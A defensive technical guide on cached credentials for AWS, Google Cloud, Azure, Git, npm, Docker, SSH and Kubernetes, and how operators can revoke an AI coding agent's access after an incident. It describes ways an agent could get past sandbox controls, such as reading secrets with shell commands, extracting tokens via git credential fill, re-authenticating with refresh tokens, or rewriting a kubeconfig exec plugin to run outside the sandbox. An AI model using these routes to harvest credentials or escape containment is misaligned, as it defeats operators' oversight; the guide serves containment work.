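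The same applies to any credential in a file. If the database password is in the project's `.env` file, a filter that removes `DB_PASSWORD` makes little difference, because the agent can read the file. An agent could also find credentials in Codex's shell snapshots, which Vaughan found to contain API keys in plain text. Hiding a file from the agent's file tools doesn't necessarily help. Docker lets developers list secret files in `.agentsignore`, which stops its agent's file tools from reading or writing them. A shell command such as `cat secrets.env` still prints the file, because it doesn't use those tools.

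A sandbox can also block shell commands from reading files that hold credentials. In OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex, one permission profile denies reads of every file in the project whose name ends in `.env`. This is more effective than filtering variables, but a development server that the agent starts inside the sandbox can't load its settings from those files.

Such a rule covers only the listed paths, and many credentials are outside the project, in the user's home directory. Command-line tools for cloud services commonly look there when they find no credential in their environment. If a filter removes `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` and the other `AWS_*` variables, the AWS command-line tool may use a saved login instead, possibly one with more permissions than those removed credentials had.

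## Credential caches of the AWS, Google Cloud and Azure command-line tools

The saved logins that a filter doesn't cover often belong to `aws`, `gcloud` or `az`, the command-line tools for Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Each tool saves a login in the user's home directory so that the developer doesn't have to sign in before every command. An agent that runs as that user can read the files or run the tool, which uses the saved login without prompting for approval.

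All three tools have logout commands. Some cancel the login at the provider, while others only delete local files. `gcloud auth revoke` does one or the other depending on the type of account.

### Where the AWS tool keeps credentials

The AWS tool has three caches, and a workspace may contain any of them, depending on how the developer signs in.

When a command needs a role, the AWS command-line tool requests temporary keys for it, saves them in `~/.aws/cli/cache` and reuses them until they expire, at most 12 hours later.

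`~/.aws/sso/cache` holds the token from a sign-in to IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service, according to Simplified Guide's *How to log in to AWS CLI with IAM Identity Center*. The AWS command-line tool exchanges this token for role keys whenever a command needs them, and current versions usually save a refresh token beside it. An administrator can let the sign-in last for up to 90 days. Role keys keep working after the sign-in expires, so access can last longer than either the sign-in or the role session limit. In AWS's example, a 20-hour sign-in and a 12-hour role session give 32 hours of access if the tool renews the role keys just before the sign-in expires.

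`aws login`, a newer command that lets developers sign in with the same account they use for the AWS website, stores its credentials in `~/.aws/login/cache`. The cache is a JSON file that contains short-term keys and a refresh token, according to AWS's *Login credentials provider*. The keys expire after 15 minutes, but the tool can renew them for up to 12 hours, so someone who copies the whole file rather than just the keys can probably keep renewing them until the session ends. Developers can move the cache by setting `AWS_LOGIN_CACHE_DIRECTORY`, so a search of the default directory may miss it.

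An agent can start the sign-in that fills the `aws login` cache. An agent following *signing-in-to-aws*, a set of instructions for coding agents from skills.sh, offers to run `aws login` and waits for the developer to agree. The developer then signs in through a browser, which leaves a new refresh token in the agent's workspace.

`aws configure` writes static keys in plain text to a separate file, `~/.aws/credentials`. The keys have no expiry date, and none of the logout commands removes them.

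For an Identity Center sign-in, `aws sso logout` deletes the local tokens and sends AWS a request to end the sign-in session, as AWS's *Logout* describes, so copied sign-in tokens stop working too. It also deletes the local copies of role keys that the tool obtained through that sign-in, but any other copies of those keys still work.

`aws logout` is for logins made with `aws login`, while `aws sso logout` is for those made with `aws sso login`. AWS's *logout* describes the first command only as clearing cached credentials and doesn't mention a request to cancel the refresh token. An operator should therefore assume that a copied refresh token works until the session reaches its limit. With `--all`, `aws logout` clears every `aws login` profile but leaves other kinds of credentials in place, so a developer who used both sign-in methods has to run both logout commands.

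### Denying a role's existing sessions

AWS doesn't revoke temporary keys once it has issued them. But it checks the role's permissions at every request, so an administrator can make the keys useless by restricting those permissions.

The AWS website has a button for this, called "Revoke active sessions". When an administrator presses it, AWS attaches a policy named `AWSRevokeOlderSessions` to the role, as AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes. If the administrator presses the button at 14:02:00, the important part of the policy looks roughly like this:

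```
"Effect": "Deny", "Action": "*", "Resource": "*",
"Condition": {
  "DateLessThan": {"aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-04T14:02:30Z"}
}
```

`aws:TokenIssueTime` is the time at which AWS created the temporary keys. AWS compares it with the time in the policy at each request. Keys created after the policy's time work normally, but AWS denies any request made with older keys, even if the role's other policies allow it.

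The time in the policy is about 30 seconds after the administrator pressed the button. A new policy takes a while to reach all of AWS's servers, and the margin covers sessions that someone obtains or renews in those first seconds. It doesn't make the policy take effect sooner, and AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that policy updates can take a few minutes.

The policy applies to everyone who uses the role. If an agent shares a role with 20 developers, all 20 lose access and have to start new sessions, and AWS warns that they may lose unsaved work. This could make an operator hesitate to apply the policy when it is needed, which is a good reason to give agents their own roles.

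Revoking a role's sessions does not affect long-term keys. Requests signed with a user's static access key have no `aws:TokenIssueTime`, so the revocation condition never matches them. An administrator has to deactivate or delete those keys separately, or the agent may still have a key in `~/.aws/credentials` that never expires.

An administrator can also deny only one user's sessions by adding a condition to the policy on `aws:userid`, which includes the session name, or on `aws:SourceIdentity`, which identifies who originally signed in. AWS recommends setting up the source identity in advance because of role chaining, in which someone uses one role's keys to take on a second role. The source identity stays the same through the whole chain, but the session name can change when the second role is taken on, so a policy that matches the old name doesn't block the second session.

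If nobody has set a source identity, the administrator also has to revoke the second role's sessions, because a policy attached to the first role doesn't affect keys AWS has already issued for the second.

Other AWS services can issue credentials that a role revocation misses. In *Temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant*, a question on AWS's support forum, a user had assumed a role and used it to obtain one-hour credentials for part of an S3 bucket. Partway through the hour, the user deleted the grant behind those credentials and added a policy to revoke the role's sessions, but could still read the files until the hour was up. One expert who replied suggested a slow policy update or a badly chosen timestamp. More likely, S3 issues these credentials through a different role, which the policy didn't cover. Either way, a deny rule on the bucket itself, which the expert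 suggested as a last resort, should work if it names the role that the credentials belong to.

### The 12-hour session at 14:00

In the running example, the agent obtained its AWS role session at 09:00, and the keys in `~/.aws/cli/cache` expire at 21:00. Suppose the company created the role itself and the agent signs in through the company's identity provider, the service that manages its employees' accounts. The workspace contains a refresh token for that provider. The table shows the results of three responses.

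| What the operator does | Session from 09:00 | Can the agent get a new session? |
|---|---|---|
| Disables the sign-in at 14:00 and does nothing else | Works until 21:00 | No |
| Revokes the role's sessions at 14:00 but leaves the sign-in active | Denied within minutes | Yes. A session that starts at 14:05 works until 02:05 |
| Disables the sign-in at 14:00, then revokes the role's sessions at 14:02 | Denied within minutes | No |

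In the middle row, the policy denies keys issued before 14:00:30, but the agent's tools can use the refresh token to sign in again and request the role a second time. The new keys are issued at 14:05, so the policy doesn't apply to them, and they expire five hours later than the original keys would have. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a tool may renew its credentials automatically when a request fails.

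The operator should therefore cut off the sign-in first and then deny the sessions. A small gap can remain even then, because the identity provider may have issued a self-contained token at 13:55, and AWS will exchange it for a role session until the token expires. Once such tokens have expired, the operator can press the button again, which moves the time in the policy forward so that it also covers those sessions. A second press is also sensible if anyone is unsure exactly when the sign-in stopped working.

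`aws login` needs extra care because its refresh token comes from AWS, not from the company's identity provider. According to AWS, the command needs two permissions, one to authorise a login and another, `signin:CreateOAuth2Token`, to create its tokens. Denying both should stop new logins and renewals. The operator can then revoke the role's sessions.

### Why AWS suggests deleting the cache

AWS's instructions for revoking a role's sessions include this command:

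```
$ rm -r ~/.aws/cli/cache
```

Deleting the AWS tool's cache is not part of the revocation itself, but helps legitimate users start working again afterward. The tool reuses cached keys until they expire, even if AWS now denies them. A developer whose session began at 09:00 could sign in again at 14:10 and still get errors, because the tool keeps sending the old keys. Deleting the cache makes the tool request new ones.

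Deleting the cache does not affect earlier copies or keys that a running program has already loaded. If an agent ran `cp -r ~/.aws /tmp/backup` at 11:00, the keys in the backup work until 21:00 unless the role's policy denies them. If the operator deletes the cache but leaves the sign-in active, the tool refills the cache at the next command.

### Roles that come from Identity Center

The procedure above doesn't work for roles that Identity Center creates, because administrators can't edit those roles directly. AWS's *Revoke user access* sets out a separate procedure. It relies on a policy that denies all actions to listed users across the company's AWS accounts, and an administrator has to set this up before an incident. The main steps are:

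1. Add the user's ID to the deny policy.
2. Remove every role assignment the user has, including those that come from membership of a group.
3. If the company uses an outside identity provider, disable the user there.
4. Delete the user's active sessions in Identity Center.
5. Disable the user in Identity Center.
6. Leave the deny policy in place for at least 12 hours.

Here the deny policy is applied before the user's sign-in is cut off, the reverse of the order for an ordinary role. This is safe because the policy matches the user's ID rather than the age of the keys, so it also denies any session the user starts later.

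The last two technical steps before the wait are deleting the user's active sessions and then disabling the user, and they are easy to do in the wrong order. Once the user is disabled, the administrator can no longer delete the sessions from the Identity Center website, and has to enable the user again, delete the sessions and disable the user a second time. The operator in the running example disabled the sign-in first, and would have this problem if the agent's role came from Identity Center. The deny policy should be in place before anyone re-enables the account.

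AWS's documentation seems inconsistent about what a disabled user can still do. Its guide to sessions says that a disabled user can't start new role sessions, but its revocation procedure warns that one with an active sign-in session can continue to take on new roles until an administrator removes the user's assignments. It is safer to assume the warning is right and remove the assignments.

If the operator removed the deny policy early, at 18:00, the keys from 09:00 would work again for three hours. The policy has no effect in the organisation's management account, which administers the other accounts, so an administrator needs to add an equivalent policy to the roles there.

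If the agent uses the developer's own sign-in, denying that user access also stops the developer's work for at least 12 hours. An organisation that expects to cut off agents separately from people has to give the agents their own identities first.

### Google Cloud's two stores

`gcloud` keeps its credentials in `~/.config/gcloud`. Splunk, which sells security monitoring software, examined the directory and found access tokens in an unencrypted database. It also found a file, `credentials.db`, containing the credential `gcloud` uses to obtain more tokens. This is a refresh token for a user account and usually a private key for a service account, which is an identity meant for software.

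The access tokens expire after 60 minutes by default, though an administrator can extend some of them to 12 hours. The refresh token lasts until the organisation's rules require the user to sign in again. According to Google Cloud, the default for newer customers is every 16 hours. Organisations created before 2023 may be set never to require this, in which case a refresh token saved last year might still work.

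When a developer activates a service account from a downloaded key file, `gcloud` saves its own copy of the private key in `~/.config/gcloud`. Deleting the downloaded file doesn't remove this copy, and the key doesn't expire by default.

Programs that use Google's code libraries usually look for credentials in a different file in the same directory, `application_default_credentials.json`. Running `gcloud auth application-default login` creates this file, which contains a refresh token in plain text. Google calls the credentials in it Application Default Credentials. They are separate from the login that `gcloud` itself uses, even when both belong to the same person, so signing out of one leaves the other working.

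Google Cloud's *gcloud auth revoke* describes three cases for the main logout command:

| Type of account | At Google | On the local disk |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Google revokes the token | `gcloud` deletes the credential |
| Service account | Nothing changes, and the key remains valid | `gcloud` prints a warning and deletes its copy |
| External account, which signs in through another provider | Nothing changes | `gcloud` prints a warning and deletes its copy |

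When revoking a user account's credential, the Google Cloud command-line tool contacts Google first and deletes the local copy only if the revocation succeeds or the token was already invalid. In a sandbox without network access, the command would presumably fail and leave the credential on disk.

A separate command, `gcloud auth application-default revoke`, revokes the Application Default Credentials and deletes their file. It doesn't affect a key file that an environment variable points to, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud auth application-default revoke*. It also doesn't affect a service account attached to a virtual machine. Programs on such a machine request tokens from a local service, so there may be no saved login to delete, and any process that can reach the service can request another token.

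An operator who has a copy of a user's token can cancel it without `gcloud` by sending it to Google's revocation address. Google cancels more than the OAuth standard requires. Sending a refresh token also cancels the access tokens that came from it, and Google Cloud says that sending an access token also invalidates the refresh token. An administrator without a copy can achieve the same effect by removing `gcloud` from the user's list of connected applications. Application Default Credentials appear in that list as Google Auth Library, so the administrator should remove both.

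Suspending the user is less reliable. In a 2025 version of its guidance, Google Cloud said that suspending a user or resetting a password doesn't invalidate tokens that an attacker already has. If the administrator restores the account within the hour, an old access token may work again.

Service accounts are harder to cut off because Google can't revoke their access tokens. Deleting the private key prevents anyone from using it to get new tokens, but tokens already issued continue to work. To block those, the administrator has to disable the whole service account, which also locks out every other program that uses it. Google recommends waiting at least 60 minutes before enabling it again, or longer if the organisation has extended token lifetimes.

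If the example's agent had a service account key instead of an AWS session, the operator might delete the key and disable the account at 14:00. An access token issued at 13:59 would expire at 14:59. Re-enabling the account at 14:30, perhaps because a colleague's program had stopped working, would give anyone with that token another 29 minutes of access.

A less disruptive option is a deny policy that blocks the account's sensitive actions. The policy typically takes two minutes to apply but may take seven minutes or longer, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. Removing the account from a group is a poor choice in an emergency because, according to Google Cloud, group changes can take hours and removals generally take longer than additions.

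The operator should also check whether the agent's account had permission to create tokens for other service accounts. If it did, the agent could have obtained tokens for those as well, and the administrator has to block each one separately.

### Azure's token cache

Microsoft's *Authenticate to Azure using Azure CLI* explains that when a developer signs in with `az login`, the Azure tool saves a refresh token and exchanges it for short-lived access tokens. The refresh token is in `msal_token_cache`, a file in the `.azure` directory of the user's home. A second file holds the logins of service principals, Azure's identities for software, and these logins often include a static secret. Microsoft says the tool encrypts both files on Windows but stores them as plain text on Linux and macOS, where most agent sandboxes run. Versions before 2.30.0 used a file called `accessTokens.json`. Current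 versions ignore it, but an old copy may remain on a machine that a developer has used for years.

The Azure tool's access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes. Its refresh token lasts 90 days by default, and each use produces a new one. The refresh token can also be used to get access tokens for other Microsoft services. For *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), the security company ERNW tested five of Microsoft's own programs, including the Azure tool, and found that each could request tokens for at least 376 Microsoft services. The use of those tokens is limited by the user's permissions, but an agent that only needed to restart one virtual machine may have a login that also gives access to the developer's email.

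`az logout` removes the account from the local cache. ERNW points out that Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, doesn't support the standard OAuth request for revoking a token. The command therefore can't use that request to cancel a copied token. To invalidate the refresh token, an administrator has to revoke the user's sessions in Entra.

On Windows, logging out of the Azure command-line tool may not stop the same user from logging back in without a password. In Vávra's *az logout will not prevent to az login without inserting credentials* (2024), a discussion on Microsoft's support forum, a user found that `az login` still worked without a password after logging out. The user also deleted the cache files and was still looking for a solution. By default, the tool signs in through a Windows component that manages accounts for many programs and keeps its own record of the sign-in. An agent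 that can run `az login` on such a machine may be able to restore a login that a developer has just removed, although it might have to choose an account in a window first.

### Which Microsoft services re-check access

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation is a partial remedy for access tokens that would otherwise outlast a revocation. Entra notifies participating services when an administrator disables a user, changes the password or revokes the refresh tokens. Those services then reject that user's access tokens even if they haven't expired.

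Microsoft lists Exchange Online, SharePoint Online, Teams and Microsoft Graph, an interface to data across many of its products, as supporting continuous access evaluation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that Azure DevOps, which hosts code, added support in 2025 and Power Platform did so in August 2026.

ERNW tested which Microsoft services support this. It used refresh tokens from the five Microsoft programs to request an access token for every Microsoft service on a public list, then checked each token for a marker that indicates support. Of the 740 tokens it could read, 33 had the marker. Azure Resource Manager, Key Vault and Azure Storage showed no sign of support.

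Those three matter most for an agent. Azure Resource Manager handles requests to create, change and delete cloud resources, and `az` requests a token for it by default. Key Vault stores passwords and keys, so an agent whose token is valid for another hour could use it to read more credentials. An operator who revokes the user's sessions might see email access stop within a minute or so and wrongly conclude that the agent can no longer delete a database.

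Even where a service supports re-checking, the program requesting the token has to ask for one that supports it too. Someone with a copied refresh token can request an ordinary token instead. This may not always work, because earlier tests by the researcher Fabian Bader found that Microsoft Graph sometimes rejected ordinary tokens too after an administrator disabled or deleted the user.

Microsoft says that re-checking can take up to 15 minutes to have an effect. ERNW measured the delay three times for each combination of service and event. SharePoint and Teams usually took 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Graph ranged from seconds to several minutes for the same event. These samples are small, but they suggest that 15 minutes is a conservative estimate.

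Tokens that a service can reject early may last up to 28 hours, on the reasoning that expiry matters less if revocation is quick. Seven of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued such tokens. If the revocation doesn't reach the service, a copied token could work for much longer than an ordinary one. Microsoft doesn't support early rejection for guest accounts, which companies often give to contractors. An administrator can bring the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting a required sign-in frequency, and ERNW found that any frequency has this effect.

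When a service rejects an unexpired token, it sends a challenge that the program has to include in its request for a new token. Wong (2025), a product manager for Azure DevOps, says developers may have to update their programs to handle these challenges. An older program may just report an authentication error.

An operator who can't wait 90 minutes can cut off access to Azure itself by removing the user's Azure roles. Azure Resource Manager looks these up separately from the token, and the change usually takes effect within about ten minutes. The operator should first revoke the user's sessions and disable the account, then check whether the agent created any service principals. Each has its own secret, which still works after the user's account is disabled.

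### Files, lifetimes and revocation compared

The paths below are for Linux and macOS. The lifetimes are defaults or documented limits, and an organisation may have changed them.

| Provider | File and contents | Lifetime | Effect of logout | Effective revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | `~/.aws/cli/cache`: temporary role keys | Up to 12 hours | `aws sso logout` deletes keys obtained through Identity Center, but copies still work | Cut off the sign-in, then revoke the role's sessions. For Identity Center roles, deny the user's ID |
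| AWS | `~/.aws/sso/cache`: sign-in token, usually with a refresh token | Sign-in lasts up to 90 days | `aws sso logout` deletes the tokens and ends the sign-in at AWS | Delete the user's active sessions in Identity Center |
| AWS | `~/.aws/login/cache`: temporary keys and a refresh token | 15 minutes, renewable for up to 12 hours | `aws logout` deletes the file | Deny the `aws login` permissions, then deny existing sessions |
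| AWS | `~/.aws/credentials`: static keys | No expiry date | None | Deactivate or delete the keys at AWS |
| Google Cloud | `~/.config/gcloud`: user's access and refresh tokens | 60 minutes for access tokens. Refresh tokens last until the next required sign-in, 16 hours for newer customers | `gcloud auth revoke` revokes them at Google and deletes them | The same command, or remove `gcloud` from the user's connected applications |
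| Google Cloud | `~/.config/gcloud`: service account's key and access tokens | No expiry by default for the key, 60 minutes to 12 hours for tokens | `gcloud auth revoke` deletes the local copy only | Delete the key and disable the account until its tokens expire |
| Google Cloud | `application_default_credentials.json`: refresh token | Until the next required sign-in | `gcloud auth revoke` has no effect. The separate `application-default` command revokes the token and deletes the file | The separate command, or remove Google Auth Library from the user's connected applications |
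| Azure | `~/.azure/msal_token_cache.json`: access and refresh tokens | 60 to 90 minutes for most access tokens, 90 days for refresh tokens | `az logout` removes the account from the local cache | Revoke the user's sessions in Entra, then remove the user's Azure roles or wait up to 90 minutes |
| Azure | `~/.azure/service_principal_entries.json`: secret or certificate details | Until the secret or certificate expires | `az logout` removes the local entry | Delete the secret or certificate in Entra, then remove the service principal's Azure roles or wait for its tokens to expire |

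## Git credential helpers, registry logins and kubeconfig files

Besides the cloud tools' caches, a developer's home directory holds logins for other tools. Git has one for the site that hosts the code, npm and Docker have theirs for the registries they download from, and `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line tool, has one for each cluster. Most of these are static keys or certificates that can last for months, and disabling the agent's sign-in usually doesn't affect them.

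### How Git gets a login from a credential helper

When a site requires a login over HTTPS, Git can prompt for a user name and password. Most developers avoid the prompts by configuring a credential helper, a program that stores credentials and gives them to other tools on request. Git runs the helper as a command, with one of three operations as the last argument. According to Git's manual, `get` returns a matching login if the helper has one, `store` saves a login, and `erase` removes matching logins from the helper's storage.

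To get a login, Git sends a credential helper a few lines of text, such as `protocol=https` and `host=github.com`, and the helper replies in the same format. The password in the reply is normally a personal access token.

Any program can use the same mechanism through the `git credential` command, and so can an AI agent:

```
$ printf 'protocol=https\nhost=github.com\n\n' | git credential fill
protocol=https
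host=github.com
username=dev
password=ghp_...
```

The last line contains the token in plain text. Some helpers keep their logins in the operating system's keychain, encrypted storage that the user unlocks with a password. If the keychain is already unlocked, the command can return the token without a prompt, according to Git. A keychain therefore protects the token well if someone steals the disk, but does little to stop an agent that runs under the developer's account.

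A developer can configure several helpers at once. Git tries each in turn until it has a user name and an unexpired password. If the site accepts the login, Git sends `store` to all the helpers, including those that didn't have it. If the site rejects the login, Git sends `erase` to all of them. *credential*, a commit message by Hickford, describes a common setup in which one helper obtains a new token through the browser and another saves it. Git used to discard the token's expiry date before passing the token to the second helper, which could later supply an expired token. Git now passes on the date and any refresh token, and its helper for the Linux keychain saves both. A keychain entry may therefore contain a refresh token as well as the access token that Git uses.

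Sending `store` to every helper creates a problem after an incident. If a push fails for lack of a login, an agent may well run `git config --global credential.helper store`, which adds a helper that saves logins in a plain text file. Suppose the developer revokes the old token a week later and types in a new one. Git saves the new token in the same file. An operator can list the helpers, and the configuration file that each one comes from, with this command:

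```
$ git config --show-origin --get-regexp '^credential\..*helper$'
```

The command should be run in every repository, because each can have its own settings. The output may also lead to other secrets, since a helper can be a short piece of shell code. One example in Git's manual reads a password from the file `.secret` in the home directory.

By default, Git ignores the repository's name when it looks up a login, so it also uses a token that a developer saved for one GitHub project for every other project there. Setting `credential.useHttpPath` to `true` makes Git look up a login for each repository separately. This changes only which token Git picks, so a token with access to 50 repositories keeps that access.

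### The cache helper, the store helper and keychains

Git comes with two simple helpers. The first, `cache`, keeps logins in the memory of a background process and deletes them after 900 seconds unless the developer sets a different time. Other programs reach that process through a socket, a file-like connection point. According to Git's documentation, only the current user can open the socket, so an agent that runs as that user can open it.

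Git sends `store` again after each successful login, so an agent that pushes every ten minutes can probably keep the token in memory all day, despite the cache's 15-minute timeout. `git credential-cache exit` ends the cache process and clears its memory immediately.

The second helper, `store`, keeps logins on disk indefinitely. It writes each one unencrypted to `~/.git-credentials` as a line such as `https://user:pass@example.com`. A second default location is `~/.config/git/credentials`, and the `--file` option lets the developer choose any other path. An `erase` request removes matching logins from both default files, but not from a copy saved under another name.

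Keychain helpers also keep logins until someone removes them. They exist for Linux, macOS and Windows, but a Linux keychain usually needs a desktop session to unlock it. Many agents run in containers or on remote servers, which often have no desktop session, so it is tempting to store logins in the plain text file instead.

### Erasing a login and revoking it

An operator who wants to clear a login from every helper can use `git credential` again:

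```
$ printf 'protocol=https\nhost=github.com\n\n' | git credential reject
```

The word "reject" is misleading, because the command doesn't contact GitHub. It sends `erase` to the helpers, and the token remains valid.

Revoking the token first usually also removes the helpers' copies, because the next time Git tries the token, the site rejects it and Git sends `erase` to every helper. A fetch from a public repository may not trigger this because it needs no login.

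GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, has a separate login, and `gh auth token` prints its token. `gh auth logout` removes the login only from the local machine, according to GitHub's *gh-auth-logout*. To revoke the token, the developer has to withdraw the tool's access in the account's settings, which cancels every token that `gh` has generated for that account on any device. A developer who does this because of one sandbox will also have to log in again on any other machines.

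### Tokens in remote URLs

Some developers and scripts put the login in the repository URL, as in `git clone https://dev:ghp_...@github.com/team/app.git`. Git saves the full URL in the repository's `.git/config` and uses it for later pushes and fetches. No credential helper is involved, so `git credential reject` doesn't remove the saved login.

Putting an access token in a repository's remote address is a common way to give a sandbox access to that one repository, but the token leaks easily. `git remote -v`, which an agent might run to see where a repository came from, prints the address with the token in it. Git also passes the address between its programs as a command-line argument, so other users may see it in the machine's process list. Git stores the address in `.git/config`, and a backup can copy that file to another system.

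Git accepts such addresses without a warning by default. According to Git, a developer can set `transfer.credentialsInUrl` to `warn`, or to `die` to make Git stop with an error. Both settings may miss a token in the user name's place, as in `https://ghp_...@github.com/team/app.git`. Hickford (2025), in *transfer.credentialsInUrl should warn about personal access tokens in user field*, asked for the check to cover that form too.

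`git remote set-url origin https://github.com/team/app.git` removes the token from one repository's configuration. If the agent copied the whole directory with `cp -r`, the copy's `.git/config` still contains the token. An operator should also search these files for `extraHeader`, a setting that adds a header to each HTTP request and sometimes contains a token.

### Loaded SSH agents

Git can also connect over SSH, which uses a pair of keys. The developer registers the public key with the site and keeps the private key in `~/.ssh`, often encrypted with a passphrase. An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a background program that holds the decrypted private key in memory so the developer types the passphrase only once. Other programs find its socket through the environment variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` and send the agent data to sign.

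An AI agent that can reach the SSH agent's socket can log in anywhere a loaded key works, but it can't get the private key through the socket. It can therefore log in only while the socket is reachable and the key remains loaded. By default, a key stays loaded until the SSH agent exits. `ssh-add -D` unloads all the keys, and `ssh-add -t 3600` loads a key for only an hour. Removing `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` from the environment is a weaker measure, because a program running as the same user can often find the socket on disk.

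A private key file without a passphrase is a more serious leak. Anyone who copies it can log in from another machine until someone removes the public key from the site or server. Even then, connections that are already open can continue, as with PostgreSQL. Some developers configure SSH to keep connections open in the background for later commands to reuse, so an operator should close those too.

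### npm and Docker logins

`npm login` saves a token in `~/.npmrc`. Since December 2025, tokens from this command have lasted two hours on npm's public registry, but developers also create longer-lived ones for automated jobs and put them in the same file. A project can also have its own `.npmrc`, which sometimes contains only a reference such as `${NPM_TOKEN}`. npm replaces the reference with the value of an environment variable, so the file itself holds no secret.

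`docker login` writes to `~/.docker/config.json`. If Docker uses a keychain helper, the file just names the helper, which works much like a Git credential helper. Otherwise, the file contains the user name and password in base64, which anyone can decode with a single command.

Docker logins also end up in clusters, because Kubernetes needs a login to download private images. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* shows how to save a registry login as a Secret, an object that a cluster uses to store sensitive values. Logging out of Docker on a laptop doesn't affect the copy in the Secret.

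The logout commands differ in whether they contact the service:

| Login | Local command | Effect of the command | What revokes the login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git personal access token | `git credential reject` | Clears the helpers, but not remote URLs | Deleting the token in the account's settings at the site |
| GitHub CLI login | `gh auth logout` | Removes the local login | Withdrawing the tool's access in the account's settings |
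| SSH key | `ssh-add -D` | Unloads keys from the SSH agent, but leaves the files | Deleting the public key from the account or server |
| npm token | `npm logout` | Removes the local token and cancels it at the registry | The same command, or `npm token revoke` |
| Docker registry login | `docker logout` | Removes the local login | Deleting the access token, or changing the password, at the registry |

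Once GitHub has revoked a token, nobody can restore it. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub also revokes tokens automatically when they expire, when nobody has used them for a year, or when someone pushes them to a public repository. The one-year rule is little help if a leftover script still uses the token every night.

### Inside a kubeconfig file

`kubectl` reads `~/.kube/config` by default, but kubeconfig files can have any name. The `KUBECONFIG` variable can list several, and `kubectl` merges them, according to Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files*. An operator who checks only the default path may miss the others.

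A small file looks like this, with the long values cut short:

```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Config
clusters:
- name: staging
  cluster:
    server: https://10.0.0.5:6443
    certificate-authority-data: LS0tLS1...
users:
- name: dev-login
  user:
    client-certificate-data: LS0tLS1...
    client-key-data: LS0tLS1...
contexts:
- name: work
  context:
    cluster: staging
    user: dev-login
current-context: work
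```

The cluster entry has a public certificate for checking the server's identity and the address of the API server, which handles all requests to the cluster. Neither is secret. The user entry contains the credential. The context pairs the two entries so that the developer can switch between clusters by name. `kubectl config delete-context work` deletes only the pairing and leaves the private key in the file.

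A user entry can contain several kinds of login, which Kubernetes' *kubeconfig (v1)* lists. Deleting the kubeconfig has a different result for each:

| Fields in the user entry | Contents | What deleting the kubeconfig leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| `client-certificate-data` and `client-key-data` | A certificate and its private key | Any other copies, which still work |
| `client-certificate` and `client-key` | Paths to a certificate and key | Both of those files |
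| `token` | A bearer token | Any other copies, which still work |
| `tokenFile` | A path to a file with a token in it | That file |
| `exec` | A command that fetches a credential | The login that the command uses |

A program that uses `tokenFile` rereads the file from time to time, but if an operator deletes the file, the program can keep using the last token it read.

`kubectl` runs the command in an `exec` entry, called an exec plugin, to get either a token or a certificate and key, usually with an expiry time. Kubernetes' *Client Authentication (v1)* recommends passing these only in memory, so the kubeconfig needs no secret of its own. The plugin still has to authenticate, and for a cloud provider's cluster it usually uses the same saved login as `aws`, `gcloud` or `az`. Some plugins also cache the tokens they fetch.

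Exec plugins carry another risk, because anyone who can edit the kubeconfig can choose the command it runs. A sandboxed agent that can write to the developer's kubeconfig could replace the plugin with its own command. The next time the developer used `kubectl`, that command would run outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions. Kubernetes advises inspecting an untrusted kubeconfig as carefully as a shell script, and the same applies to one an agent could have changed.

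### Cutting off a client certificate

Tremolo, a company that sells authentication software for Kubernetes, points out that administrators can't revoke an individual client certificate because Kubernetes never checks for revocation. The API server reads the user's name and groups from the certificate itself. Kubernetes also keeps no permanent record of the client certificates a cluster has issued, so an administrator may not know how many exist.

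Replacing the certificate authority avoids this problem but takes a lot of work. The administrator creates a new authority, issues new certificates to the cluster's components and to every user who has one, and then removes the old authority from the list that the API server trusts. The agent's certificate works until that last step.

Most administrators would first try to make the certificate useless. After the API server identifies a user, it checks what the user may do, normally by looking for role bindings, which are records in the cluster that grant permissions to a user or group. If an administrator deletes the user's bindings, the certificate still proves who the user is, but the API server denies nearly all of the user's new requests. Requests already under way, such as an open shell in a container, can continue.

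The first step is to find out whose name and groups are in the certificate:

```
$ kubectl config view --raw --minify \
    -o jsonpath='{.users[0].user.client-certificate-data}' |
    base64 -d | openssl x509 -noout -subject -enddate
subject=O = web-team, CN = alice
notAfter=Dec  1 08:00:00 2027 GMT
```

`CN` is the user name and `O` is a group. The command prints nothing from the private key, so its output is safe to share. Here the certificate belongs to the user `alice` in the group `web-team`, although the kubeconfig entry is named `dev-login`. That name exists only in the file, so searching the cluster's bindings for it would find nothing.

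Groups make it harder to revoke alice's access. An administrator can't remove alice from `web-team`, because the certificate will list the group until it expires. If `web-team` has a role binding, deleting it also locks out everyone else in the group. To avoid that, the administrator can create a new group with the same permissions and issue new certificates to the other members before deleting the old binding.

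Role bindings refer to users by name, so bindings for "alice" apply to both her old certificate and any new one issued under that name. If an administrator deletes the bindings, then restores them after issuing a new certificate, the old certificate regains its permissions too. The developer's next login therefore needs a different user name, and its permissions shouldn't come through the old group.

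Deleting bindings doesn't revoke the access of members of the group `system:masters`, because the API server gives them unrestricted access without checking any bindings, according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*. Trend Micro notes in its security checks for Kubernetes that some clusters create an emergency certificate in this group by default. If a copy of that certificate was in the agent's workspace, the administrator has to replace the certificate authority or accept the risk until the certificate expires.

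### Service account tokens

Programs that run inside a Kubernetes cluster usually have a service account. An agent may find a service account's token in the `token` field of a kubeconfig. If the agent runs in a pod (a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts and stops together), there is normally a token at `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`.

A token like this contains the pod's name and unique identifier. The API server checks on each request that the pod still exists, so once the pod is deleted, the server rejects every copy of the token, including any that the agent sent elsewhere. A new pod with the same name gets a different identifier, so creating one doesn't make the old token valid again.

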